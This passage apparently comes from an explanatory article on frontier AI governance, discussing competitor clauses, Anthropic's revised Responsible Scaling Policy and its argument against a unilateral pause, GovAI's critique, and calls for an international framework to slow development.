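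The game also shows that a competitor clause can be useful. By saying it will restrain itself if others do, a company tells rivals who had doubted it that mutual restraint is possible. But rivals must be able to check each other's restraint. Anthropic acknowledges that its commitments depend on other developers demonstrating their safety in a way outsiders can follow, and a company without a published framework hasn't taken the first step toward doing so.

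All of this assumes that companies prefer mutual restraint. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing, whatever the other did. No promise or published framework would change that, but an outside penalty could. If fines or lost customers reduced the payoff from racing by 3 points, restraint would be the better choice in both versions of the game.

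### Whether restraint by one company helps

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

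Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. In the comments, one reader quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, which said that developers would delay a model "if needed" to get protections in place. The reader thought it would be odd to read this as "only if other companies delayed too".

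GovAI's researchers disliked the change to Anthropic's policy at first but came around to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

But GovAI's researchers also credit the pledge with making it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate protection. They add that an actual pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger, and might have pushed governments and rivals to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release anyway is unlikely to have that effect. The researchers also argue that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for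 regulation.

The lag between developers is another reason for doubt. If Anthropic paused for a few weeks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be the most likely to overtake it, and both have frameworks. On most estimates, the holdouts with open models would need several months to catch up. So a short pause wouldn't put the least careful developer in front, although xAI, which has a thin framework, might benefit. OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 and still released the model in September.

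The defence is much stronger for a long pause. According to GovAI, Karnofsky says that the highest standard of security, which goes beyond anything Anthropic now promises, isn't currently possible. A company that had promised to wait for it could still be waiting long after every holdout had overtaken it. Companies would need an agreement that also covers the holdouts for a pause that long.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). But the Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' own proposals for a joint pause don't specify what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.
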